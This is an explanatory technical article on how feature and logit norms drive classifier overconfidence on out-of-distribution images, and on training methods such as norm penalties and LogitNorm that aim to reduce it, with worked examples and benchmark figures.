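# Regularising feature norm in training to make a classifier less confident on unfamiliar inputs

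## How feature norm sets confidence, and how detection is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns every picture it is given to one of a fixed list of classes. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will give a photograph of a brick wall one of those ten labels, often with a high probability, which people usually read as the network's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

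A classifier's overconfidence on unfamiliar pictures comes partly from the length, or norm, of its feature vector, the list of numbers it turns a picture into before computing probabilities. The longer the vector, the more extreme the probabilities tend to be, and ordinary training lengthens it for familiar and unfamiliar pictures alike. Several groups have therefore changed the training so that the norm is small on inputs unlike the training data. Some penalise the norm, some remove it from the loss (the quantity that training minimises), and some give it a target.

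### From picture to probability

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write h for the feature vector, the output of every layer but the last. In ResNet-18, a small standard image network, h has 512 entries. The last layer is linear. It multiplies h by a matrix W, which holds one row of weights per class, and adds a vector of constants b, the bias:

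z = Wh + b

The entries of z are the logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Any vector other than zero is a length times a direction. For the features, h = ‖h‖ · u, where the feature norm ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and u has length 1. If w_c is the row of W for class c, and θ_c the angle between that row and h, then

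z_c = ‖w_c‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_c + b_c

The norm of h multiplies the first term by the same factor for every class. The angles, and to a lesser extent the lengths of the weight rows, determine which class scores highest.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, make the same split for the logit vector. They prove that multiplying all the logits by a number s > 1 never changes the predicted class and never lowers its probability. Multiplication by a positive number keeps the logits in order, which settles the class. For the probability, divide the top and bottom of the softmax by the largest term, so that the winning class gets 1 / Σ_j exp(−s(z_max − z_j)). No gap z_max − z_j is negative, so a larger s can only shrink the terms of the sum. Three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 show the size of the effect:

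| Multiplier | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.42, 0.33, 0.25 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 3 | 6, 3, 0 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.002 |

As the multiplier approaches zero, all three probabilities approach one third. As it grows, the top one approaches 1. The first class wins throughout.

The logits are Wh + b, so doubling the feature vector h doubles Wh but leaves the bias b unchanged. Changing the length of h can therefore change the predicted class. If Wh = (2, 1, 0) and b = (0, 0, 1), the logits are (2, 1, 1) and the first class wins. Shrinking h to a quarter of its length makes them (0.5, 0.25, 1), and the third class wins. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) drops b from the formula, and without it the length of h has no effect on the predicted class. A long feature vector can also still give flat probabilities, because with 512 features and ten classes, at least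 502 independent directions in feature space have no effect on Wh.

The methods aim to make the feature norm large on familiar inputs and small on unfamiliar ones, so that confidence falls on the unfamiliar inputs without changing the predicted class. Ordinary networks already show some of this gap. Abrahao measured it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, taking each norm from the average of all features. Unfamiliar images that resembled the training classes had 0.836 times the norm of the training images, and images that hardly resembled them had 0.761 times. The separability ratio, which is the mean norm on familiar inputs divided by the mean norm on unfamiliar ones, is therefore about 1.20 for the first group and 1.31 for the second.

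A gap of that size barely changes the probabilities when the logits are large. For example, logits of (20, 10, 0) give a top probability of 0.99995, and multiplying them by 0.836 only lowers it to 0.9998. This motivates training that widens the gap or keeps the logits small.

### New classes and changed appearances

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. Taken literally, this definition of OOD covers almost any change to a picture, but benchmarks restrict it to new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has classes such as airplane, bird and truck, so a picture of an apple or a mountain is OOD. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) likewise requires that the ID and OOD label sets share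 no labels.

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs barely resemble them. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, a photograph of a bottle is near-OOD because it shows a specific object, much as the training photographs do. A handwritten digit or a close-up of a textured surface is far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) classes a dataset as near-OOD if it differs from the training set only in its classes, and as far-OOD if it also has an obviously different visual style. A good far-OOD result may therefore be partly due to the difference in style.

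Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look (noise, blur, lighting) while their classes stay the same. Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should accept such inputs, such as a blurry photo of a dog when "dog" is a known class. A detector based on feature norm might reject the photo, because blur could shorten a feature vector just as a new class could. Most experiments on feature norm test new classes, so they give little evidence about how it responds to covariate shift.

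### Scores for familiarity

A detector gives each image a score, which should be higher for familiar images, and rejects images that score below a threshold. The simplest score is the softmax confidence, the largest of the p_c, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It is usually abbreviated MSP, for maximum softmax probability.

The energy score is log Σ_j exp(z_j), or T · log Σ_j exp(z_j / T) at a chosen temperature T. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines energy as the negative of this quantity, so low energy indicates a familiar input. At T = 1, the logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score, and this subtraction removes any constant shared by all the logits. Logits of (12, 11, 10) have the same softmax as (2, 1, 0), with a top probability of 0.67, but their energy score is 12.41 instead of 2.41. Liu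 and colleagues compare the two scores on a CIFAR-10 image and a photo of a house number. The MSP was 1.0 for the first and 0.99 for the second, which barely distinguishes them, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. The energy score also keeps changing with feature norm when the MSP has levelled off near 1.

The KNN score is computed from features rather than logits. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) store the feature vectors of the training images. The score is the negative distance from a new image's vector to the k-th nearest stored vector, so higher again means more familiar. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Before measuring distances, they scale every vector to length 1. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between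 them, so the score depends only on direction. Shrinking h therefore leaves the score unchanged, and training on the norm can change it only by changing the directions of the features. Sun and colleagues scale the vectors because ID features were longer and therefore often further apart from one another, whereas a distance score needs them to be close together. Abrahao writes the formula with raw feature vectors, so in that version the norm also affects the score.

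### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose five ID images score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and five OOD images score 0.92, 0.70, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.40. The ID images score higher than 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3 of the OOD images, respectively. That is 21 of the 25 ID–OOD pairs, so AUROC is 84%. Accepting at least 95% of five ID images means accepting all five, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the five OOD images score at least 0.60, so FPR95 is 40%.

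If the lowest ID image score drops from 0.60 to 0.45, AUROC falls slightly to 76%, but FPR95 doubles to 80% because the threshold has to drop with that one score. FPR95 can also change much more than AUROC in real results. When Liu and colleagues replaced the MSP with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network, average FPR95 fell from 51.04% to 33.01%, while AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%.

FPR95 also depends on which group counts as positive. Wei and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, count ID inputs as positive, as above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the original ten scores, this gives 60% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, so it is safer to compare across papers.

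Both metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can detect unfamiliar inputs well even when its probabilities are not believable. The digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on random noise, but its AUROC against that noise was still 90% because real digits usually scored even higher.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a group of images with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy has a gap of ten points. Temperature is a number T that divides the logits (or, in some methods, the features). A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that fitting one temperature after training is often the most effective way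 to fix poor calibration, and it leaves accuracy unchanged.

A feature norm acts roughly like an inverse temperature that varies from image to image. A single temperature shared by all images helps a detector less, though it can slightly change how images rank by confidence. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report a far-OOD AUROC of 85.23% for the plain MSP and 87.56% with a fitted temperature.

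### Neural collapse

Several methods that set targets for the norm base their theory on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues found late in training, once the network classifies essentially all its training images correctly. The features of each class converge to the class mean. The class means, measured from the average of all features, become equal in length and separated by equal angles, which are as large as the number of classes allows. With C classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/(C − 1), so ten class means are about 96 degrees apart. The rows of W align with the class means, and the network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest. Papyan and colleagues saw this trend across seven datasets and three families of network.

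If the collapse were complete, familiar inputs would have one common length, and a shorter vector would stand out. But the definition concerns training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that features of test images fail to collapse in the same way in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and a detector has to work on test images. (Neural collapse has nothing to do with model collapse, the decay of generative models through self-consuming feedback loops, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains.)

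### The OpenOOD benchmark

OpenOOD is a shared body of code and test sets for comparing detectors. Yang and colleagues released it in 2022 because papers kept choosing their own test sets, sometimes only those on which their method did well. In version 1.5 Zhang and colleagues enlarged the ImageNet part of the benchmark and added a smaller version of it, ImageNet-200. The datasets are now paired as follows:

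| Training classes from | Near-OOD tests | Far-OOD tests |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and Places365 contains photos of scenes. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that takes less compute to train on. With so many classes, it is hard to judge which test sets are near in meaning, so for ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors and called the harder ones "near".

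The benchmark also excludes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR and 1,305 scene images that showed ID classes. Settings are tuned on separate validation images, whose OOD classes do not appear in the test. The benchmark leaves out a resized version of the scene collection LSUN because obvious artefacts in its images make detection trivial. Liu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both include resized LSUN in their averages, which may make their results look somewhat better. The benchmark is still widely used. Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 differently trained networks on it, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same suites.

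As a baseline for ordinary training, Zhang and colleagues report near-OOD AUROCs on CIFAR-10 of 88.03% for the MSP, 87.58% for the energy score and 90.64% for KNN, averaged over three ResNet-18 runs. On ImageNet-1K, with one ResNet-50, the figures are 76.02%, 75.89% and 71.10%, so KNN drops from the best of the three scores to the worst. Far-OOD inputs are usually easier to detect than near-OOD ones, but on CIFAR-100 the MSP reaches 80.27% on the near sets and only 77.76% on the far sets.

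## Ordinary training, with and without a penalty on the norm

The baseline networks above learned with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For an image whose correct class is y, the loss is −log p_y. Substituting the softmax gives

L = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−(z_y − z_j)))

If the network already classifies the image correctly, every gap z_y − z_j is positive, so multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 widens the gaps and lowers the loss. With logits of (2, 1, 0) and the first class correct, the loss is 0.41, and tripling the logits lowers it to 0.05. If the second class is correct, tripling them raises the loss from 1.41 to 3.05. Mistakes therefore limit how large the logits grow, but late in training a network makes hardly any on its training images. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that for any classifier with perfect training accuracy, multiplying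 every logit by the same number above 1 lowers the average loss.

### How far the norms grow

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) derives the exact rate at which a linear classifier's weights grow under gradient descent when the classifier can separate the training data perfectly. No finite weight vector minimises the loss on such data. After t steps the weight vector is roughly ŵ log t, where ŵ is a fixed vector in the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin, and the loss shrinks like 1/t. The direction of the weights therefore settles, while their length grows slowly but without limit, roughly doubling between a thousand steps and a million. The proof covers deep networks only in a restricted setting where one layer is trained.

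Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, can stop the growth, but only at a high level. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, 2026) trained a small transformer on modular addition, using a version of cross-entropy that avoids rounding errors. They tracked the margin, the correct logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of the others. With weight decay and a common optimiser setting, the margin levelled off at about 18, which puts the probability of the correct class about two parts in a hundred million below 1. In a similar task without weight decay, the margin kept climbing.

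Other losses produce much shorter logit vectors. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an average logit norm of 11.52 with cross-entropy and 0.78 with squared error, both for predictive-coding networks, which learn by a different procedure from standard networks. Squared error gives each logit a finite target and penalises overshooting it.

Wei and colleagues tracked the logit norm of a wide residual network (WRN-40-2) while training it on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The norm rose on CIFAR-10 images (ID) and also on SVHN house numbers (OOD), which the network never saw in training. It ended at 12.80 on the ID images and 10.91 on the OOD images, a separability ratio of 1.17. The OOD norm rises because the network processes both kinds of image with the same weights, and weights that increase the norm for one kind usually increase it for the other. In one example pair, the softmax confidence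 was 1.0 for both the ID and the OOD image.

Those are norms of the logit vector, which depends on W as well as on the features. In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023) measured both norms in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, again with SVHN as the OOD set. The feature norms were 6.16 on CIFAR-10 and 5.43 on SVHN, a ratio of 1.13, and the logit norms were 10.25 and 8.22, a ratio of 1.25.

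### Why familiar images still get longer vectors

Ordinary training produces a gap in feature norm between familiar and OOD images, even though it uses no OOD images. Regmi and colleagues explain the gap by the ReLU units that produce the features. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a positive output indicates that the image contains some pattern the network learned in training. An unfamiliar image lacks many of these patterns, so its feature vector is shorter.

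*Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) explains the norm mathematically as the maximum logit of a classifier hidden in the network. For the last hidden layer, replacing every weight in W with its sign, +1 or −1, gives a cruder classifier. It scores a class by adding up the features that have a positive weight for that class and subtracting the rest. If training has aligned the features with the correct class so well that only those with weight +1 are active, the score for that class is the sum of all the features. Because ReLU features are never negative, this sum is also their L1 norm, the sum of absolute values.

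For example, suppose the signs are (+1, +1, −1, −1) for "cat" and (−1, −1, +1, +1) for "truck". A cat photograph with features (3, 2, 0, 0) scores 5 for "cat", which equals its L1 norm. An unfamiliar image with features (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 0 for both classes and has an L1 norm of 2. The alignment is imperfect here, so the norm and the top score differ. If s_k is the score for class k and b_k its row of signs, Park and colleagues bound the difference by

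0 ≤ ‖h‖₁ − s_k ≤ ‖h‖_∞ · ‖sign(h) − b_k‖₁

where ‖h‖_∞ is the largest feature and sign(h) is +1 for active features and −1 for the rest. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between the norm and the top score did shrink as training went on.

To conclude from the theorem that unfamiliar images have smaller norms, one must also assume that the hidden classifier is less confident on them. Park and colleagues take this assumption from earlier theory that holds under certain regularity conditions. It can fail, because classifiers can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, which is the original problem. The theorem is also about the L1 norm, which can behave differently from the Euclidean norm. For example, the vectors (5, 0, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) both have Euclidean length 5, but their L1 norms are 5 and 10.

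A relabelling experiment supports the idea that the signal comes from learning to tell images apart, whatever the classes are. Park and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under five labelling schemes: the real classes, random binary labels, a separate class for each image, a separate class for each image and its altered copies, and one label for everything. The norm separated OOD images from the training images under every scheme except the last. It separated OOD images from new ID images only when the images within a class had something in common. With random labels, the norm mostly reflected whether the network had memorised an image.

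Park and colleagues also reject the older argument that minimising cross-entropy by itself makes the norm of familiar images as large as possible. In their network with weight decay, the overall norm fell during training, but the gap between ID and OOD images remained. The size of the norms and the gap can therefore change separately, so a method that only makes the norms smaller may not change the gap.

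The L1 norm detected unfamiliar images well in their CIFAR-10 network, with an average AUROC of 92.4%, against 90.7% for the MSP. On ImageNet-1K it reached only 57.99%, against 86.88% for the MSP. Dividing the L1 norm by the number of active features raised the ImageNet figure to 92.32%. This worked because familiar images activated fewer features than unfamiliar ones, which complicates Regmi and colleagues' account. An unfamiliar image may match no learned pattern strongly but still match many weakly, and the L1 norm adds up these weak activations.

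### Why the signal is weak

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, used the Euclidean feature norm as the score and got lower results from ordinary training:

| Training data | Network | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 82.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
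| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 77.7% | 77.8% |
| German traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 45.7% | 49.4% |

For the traffic-sign network, the norm did no better than chance. Haas and colleagues suggest that Park and colleagues' results depend on much longer training (800 epochs) and extra layers, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Their explanation for the weak signal is neural collapse. Earlier theory gives a lower bound on cross-entropy for k classes, when no feature vector is longer than ρ:

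L ≥ log(1 + (k − 1) exp(−ρ · (√k / (k − 1)) · ‖W‖_F))

Here ‖W‖_F is the overall size of the last layer's weights. The loss reaches the bound only if the collapse is complete, so the lowest possible loss requires equal norms.

A two-class example shows why training pushes feature norms towards equality. Suppose two training images have logit gaps of 2 and 6. Their losses are 0.127 and 0.002, or 0.129 in total. If both gaps were 4, the average gap would be the same, but the total loss would be 0.036. The slope of the loss is also about 48 times steeper at a gap of 2 than at a gap of 6, so training lengthens the shorter feature vector much faster than the longer one, and the difference between their lengths shrinks.

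Detection also depends on the feature norms of unfamiliar images. Haas and colleagues hypothesise that the network reaches equal norms by becoming insensitive to its input, so that it produces vectors of about the same length for any input. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, they compared the feature norms of CIFAR-10 test images, SVHN images, CIFAR-10 images with scrambled pixels, and pure noise. The average norm was almost the same for all four, and norms varied little within each. When they grouped the CIFAR-10 test images by norm, accuracy tended to rise with the norm, but the trend was noisy.

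The comparison fits the hypothesis, but their other results fit it less well. They report that much more neural collapse occurs between epochs 60 and 350. If collapse were erasing the signal, the norm should become a worse detector over that period, but its AUROC rose from 65.6% to 77.8% against SVHN and from 77.1% to 81.0% against CIFAR-100. Classification accuracy also rose, from 89.8% to 93.7%, so better features may have outweighed the effect of collapse. Neural collapse may well limit how useful the norm can be as a detector, but the amount of collapse does not predict how well the norm works.

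### Splitting the logit into angle and length

Zhang and Xiang, in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), tested how much the norm contributes to a common score, the maximum logit. They leave out the bias and treat all the rows of W as equally long, which is nearly true late in training. The maximum logit is then the largest cosine between the features and a row of W, times the feature norm, times a constant. Each factor can serve as a score by itself. On a WRN-40-2 trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over six OOD sets, the results were:

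| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence (MSP) | 76.21% |
| Largest cosine | 81.78% |
| Feature norm | 56.93% |
| Maximum logit (cosine × norm) | 80.96% |
| Weighted sum of cosine and norm | 82.34% |

The cosine alone beats the product by less than one point, so the norm slightly weakens the maximum logit. Multiplication weights the two factors equally, even though the norm is far less reliable. Suppose a familiar image has a cosine of 0.6 and a norm of 10, and an unfamiliar one has 0.5 and 13. The cosine correctly ranks the familiar image higher, but the products are 6 and 6.5, so the maximum logit ranks the unfamiliar one higher. The norm is still useful, since the weighted sum beats the cosine by about half a point. Detectors continue to use the norm to supplement another score. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes one, Neural Collapse Inspired, that scores how well the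 features align with the predicted class's weights and adds a term for the feature norm.

Zhang and Xiang explain the weak norm differently from Haas and colleagues. An ordinary linear last layer allows a network to lower its loss by lengthening the features of easy images and neglecting hard ones. A hard familiar image can then end up with a shorter vector than an unfamiliar image. On this account, norms vary too much among familiar images, whereas Haas and colleagues think they vary too little across all images. Both can be right, because a detector needs familiar images to have similar norms and unfamiliar images to have shorter ones. Equal norms help only if unfamiliar images don't share them, since a score that is the same for every input can't separate the two groups.

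Zhang and Xiang tried to make the familiar features more uniform by adding center loss, which pulls the features of each class towards their mean. The norm's AUROC rose from 56.93% to 64.88%, but the cosine's fell from 81.78% to 78.96%, and the maximum logit got worse overall. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also finds that center loss harms OOD detection. The paper's detector measures distances between features, so it may also perform worse when features lose detail in their directions. Focal loss, which gives hard images more weight, lowered the norm's AUROC to 43.85%, worse than chance.

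Changing the last layer improved the norm's AUROC far more. When Zhang and Xiang replaced the linear layer with one that uses only the cosines, the AUROC rose to 76.39%, and adding center loss raised it to 89.85%. With a cosine-only layer, lengthening the features of easy images no longer lowers the loss.

### Adding a penalty

If cross-entropy makes the norms too large, the obvious remedy is to add the norm to the loss:

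L_total = L + λ · norm

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is older than its use in OOD detection. *Normalized Direction-preserving Adam* (2017) proposed a squared penalty on the logits because their magnitude "tends to grow larger than expected".

The supplement to *T2FNorm* tests a penalty on the feature norm, with λ = 0.01 chosen to leave accuracy unaffected. FPR95 improved slightly, from 53.4% to 50.9%, but AUROC fell from 90.7% to 89.1%. Wei and colleagues instead penalised the logit norm in their CIFAR-10 network, and detection became much worse, as FPR95 rose from 49.52% to 57.62% and AUROC fell from 91.55% to 73.27%.

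| Source | Training | ID norm | OOD norm | Separability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T2FNorm*, features | No penalty | 11.8 | 10.3 | 1.15 |
| | Feature penalty | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.07 |
| Wei and colleagues, logits | No penalty | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.17 |
| | Logit penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.09 |

The first row pairs detection scores from the paper's CIFAR-10 baseline with norms of 11.8 and 10.3, which match its CIFAR-100 network. The CIFAR-10 network had the norms given earlier, 6.16 and 5.43. This makes it unclear how much the penalty shrank the features, so the ratios are a safer comparison than the sizes. The penalised ratio of 1.07 is lower than the unpenalised ratio on either dataset (1.13 on CIFAR-10 and 1.15 on CIFAR-100), even allowing for rounding.

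Both penalties made the norms smaller and the ID and OOD norms more alike. The logit penalty did prevent overconfidence, but it left the network nearly as confident on house numbers as on the classes it learned. With ten classes, a logit vector of length r can give a top probability of at most 1 / (1 + 9 exp(−1.054r)). At Wei and colleagues' average norms, this limit is above 0.999 for both kinds of image without the penalty. With the penalty, it is 0.45 for ID images and 0.41 for OOD images.

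The change in the ratios does not fully explain why detection got worse. The ratios fell by about 0.08 in both experiments, but AUROC dropped by 1.6 points in one and 18 in the other. A ratio of means does not capture how widely the norms spread around each mean, and a penalty can also change the directions of the vectors.

### Why the penalty fails

The training set contains only ID images, so the loss does not depend on how long OOD vectors are. A simplified case shows what the penalty does to the images it applies to. Take two classes, and let a single number m be both the gap between the logits and the length under penalty. The total loss for a correctly classified image is log(1 + exp(−m)) + λm, which is lowest at

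m = log(1/λ − 1)

Without the penalty, m would grow without limit. With λ = 0.01 it stops at 4.6, and with λ = 0.1 at 2.2. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, prove more generally that, in linear classifiers, penalties of this kind make the logits cluster around finite targets for each training example. At λ = 0.5 or above, the best length in the simplified case is zero, and the network gives every image the same probabilities. Wei and colleagues had a similar problem. They needed a large λ to keep the norm down, but their network sometimes failed to converge when λ was too large.

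The penalty thus sets a new, shorter length for the feature vectors of familiar images. The vectors of unfamiliar images also shrink as a side effect, because those images pass through the same weights, but nothing makes them shrink more than those of familiar images. In Wei and colleagues' experiment they shrank slightly less, with the average norm falling by a factor of 6.3 for OOD images and 6.7 for ID images.

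A second weakness of penalising the features is that the penalty can fall without making the classifier less confident. The logits are Wh + b, so dividing h by some number and multiplying W by the same number leaves them unchanged. For example, if h = (4, 3), with length 5, and the rows of W are (2, 0) and (0, 1), with no bias, then the logits are 8 and 3 and the top probability is 0.993. Dividing the features by ten and multiplying the weights by ten gives h = (0.4, 0.3), with length 0.5, and rows (20, 0) and (0, 10). The logits are still 8 and 3, so the confidence is the same, but the penalty has fallen by 90%.

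The same holds for an unfamiliar image with features (3, 2), logits of 6 and 2, and a top probability of 0.982. The rescaling changes its features to (0.3, 0.2) but leaves its logits and probability the same. The separability ratio also stays at 1.39 (5 / 3.61 before and 0.5 / 0.361 after).

Weight decay discourages this rescaling, because it penalises the larger W, but does not prevent it. In the example, suppose the feature penalty has λ = 0.01 and weight decay adds 0.00025 times the sum of the squared weights (the common setting of 0.0005). If the rescaling factor is s, the two terms add up to 0.05/s + 0.00125s². This sum is lowest at s ≈ 2.7, which shortens the features from 5 to about 1.8 without changing any probability. *T2FNorm* gives no weight sizes for its penalised network, so it is unclear how much of the shrinkage there came from such rescaling.

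A penalty on the logits prevents this, since it applies after the multiplication by W. Yet the logit penalty damaged detection far more than the feature penalty did. The more general fault is therefore that neither penalty acts specifically on unfamiliar images. Later methods address this either by removing the length from the loss or by training on outliers, which are images from outside the known classes.

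## Normalising the logits during training

LogitNorm removes the length of the logit vector from the loss. Wei and colleagues proposed it in the same paper in which they tried the logit penalty. In training, it divides the logits z by their own norm and by a constant τ before applying cross-entropy:

L = −log( exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σ_j exp(z_j / (τ‖z‖)) )

During training, the logit vector for every image therefore has length 1/τ when it enters the softmax. At test time, the detector uses the raw logits, whose lengths still vary from image to image.

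### Why only direction lowers the loss

Multiplying z by a positive number multiplies ‖z‖ by the same number, so z/‖z‖ doesn't change. With τ = 1 and the first class correct, logits of (2, 1, 0) and (6, 3, 0) both give a loss of 0.72. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the same tripling cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.05. With LogitNorm, the network can lower the loss only by changing the direction of z. For three classes, the loss is lowest, at 0.46, when z points in the direction of (2, −1, −1).

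The gradient leads to the same conclusion. Let p be the vector of probabilities, e_y the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and ẑ the logit vector scaled to length 1. Then

∂L/∂z = (I − ẑẑᵀ)(p − e_y) / (τ‖z‖)

The factor I − ẑẑᵀ removes whatever points along z, so the gradient is always at right angles to the logit vector.

The loss doesn't depend on the size of the last layer either, because halving W and b just halves every logit. Weight decay can therefore shrink that layer without raising the loss. This probably explains why Regmi and colleagues found unusually smooth last-layer weights, close to zero, in networks trained with LogitNorm.

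As with the penalty, the training set contains no unfamiliar images, so it isn't obvious why their logits end up shorter than those of familiar ones. Wei and colleagues leave the theory to future work. One possible reason is that each training step would move an image's logit vector at right angles to itself, making it slightly longer, just as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either side. Training would then keep lengthening the logits of the images it uses, while weight decay shortened the logits of all images. This explanation is only rough, because training changes the weights rather than the logits directly.

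### The lower bound and the choice of τ

With the length fixed, the loss can't reach zero. Wei and colleagues prove that for k classes

L ≥ log(1 + (k − 1) e^(−2/τ))

The bound holds because every entry of a vector of length 1/τ lies between −1/τ and 1/τ, so the correct logit can exceed each of the others by at most 2/τ. For ten classes, the bound is 0.797 at τ = 1 and about 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ at τ = 0.04.

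No network can actually reach this bound with more than two classes. If the correct logit were 1/τ, it would use up the whole length and all the others would have to be zero. The largest average lead is √(k/(k − 1))/τ, so the lowest attainable loss is

log(1 + (k − 1) exp(−√(k/(k − 1)) / τ))

For ten classes, this gives a bound of 1.42 at τ = 1, nearly twice the published one, and about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at τ = 0.04. At τ = 1, even an image whose logits pointed in the ideal direction would get a top probability of only 0.24 during training. Wei and colleagues say that a high bound makes optimisation difficult, and they found that detection was worse when τ was large.

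They searched values of τ from 0.001 to 0.05 and chose 0.04 for CIFAR-10, using Gaussian noise as the unfamiliar validation data. The search takes a lot of compute because each value requires training another network. Noise is also about as far from the training classes as an input can be, so a τ that works well on noise may not be the best for near-OOD images.

### The original experiment

Wei and colleagues trained a WRN-40-2 for 200 epochs with each loss and repeated everything with five random seeds. They scored images by softmax confidence. The table gives FPR95 for cross-entropy, then LogitNorm:

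| OOD set | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 64.13% → 28.64% | 84.11% → 70.67% |
| SVHN | 50.33% → 8.03% | 79.09% → 45.98% |
| LSUN, cropped | 33.34% → 2.37% | 67.94% → 13.93% |
| LSUN, resized | 42.52% → 10.93% | 82.21% → 68.68% |
| iSUN | 46.56% → 12.28% | 84.50% → 71.47% |
| Places365 | 60.23% → 31.64% | 81.09% → 80.20% |
| Average | 49.52% → 15.65% | 79.82% → 58.49% |

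Average AUROC rose from 91.55% to 96.91% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.10% to 85.73% on CIFAR-100. Other networks also improved on CIFAR-10. FPR95 fell from 47.74% to 15.82% on a ResNet-34 and from 50.41% to 18.57% on a DenseNet.

The resized LSUN images, which OpenOOD leaves out because of their artefacts, have little effect on the CIFAR-10 averages. Without them, the averages would be 50.9% and 16.6%. On CIFAR-100, the improvement varies more across datasets. House numbers and cropped LSUN scenes account for about two thirds of the total improvement, and the result on Places365 improves by less than one point.

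The logit norms changed as intended. On the CIFAR-10 network they averaged 1.48 for familiar images and 0.49 for unfamiliar images of house numbers, a separability ratio of 3.0. The ratio was 1.17 with ordinary training and 1.09 with the logit penalty. The top probability at these average norms can be at most 0.35 for a familiar image and 0.16 for an unfamiliar one. In the example pair, where both images had scored 1.0 under cross-entropy, the familiar image now scored 0.66 and the unfamiliar one 0.14. A confidence of 0.66 requires a logit norm of at least 2.7, so that familiar image was not typical.

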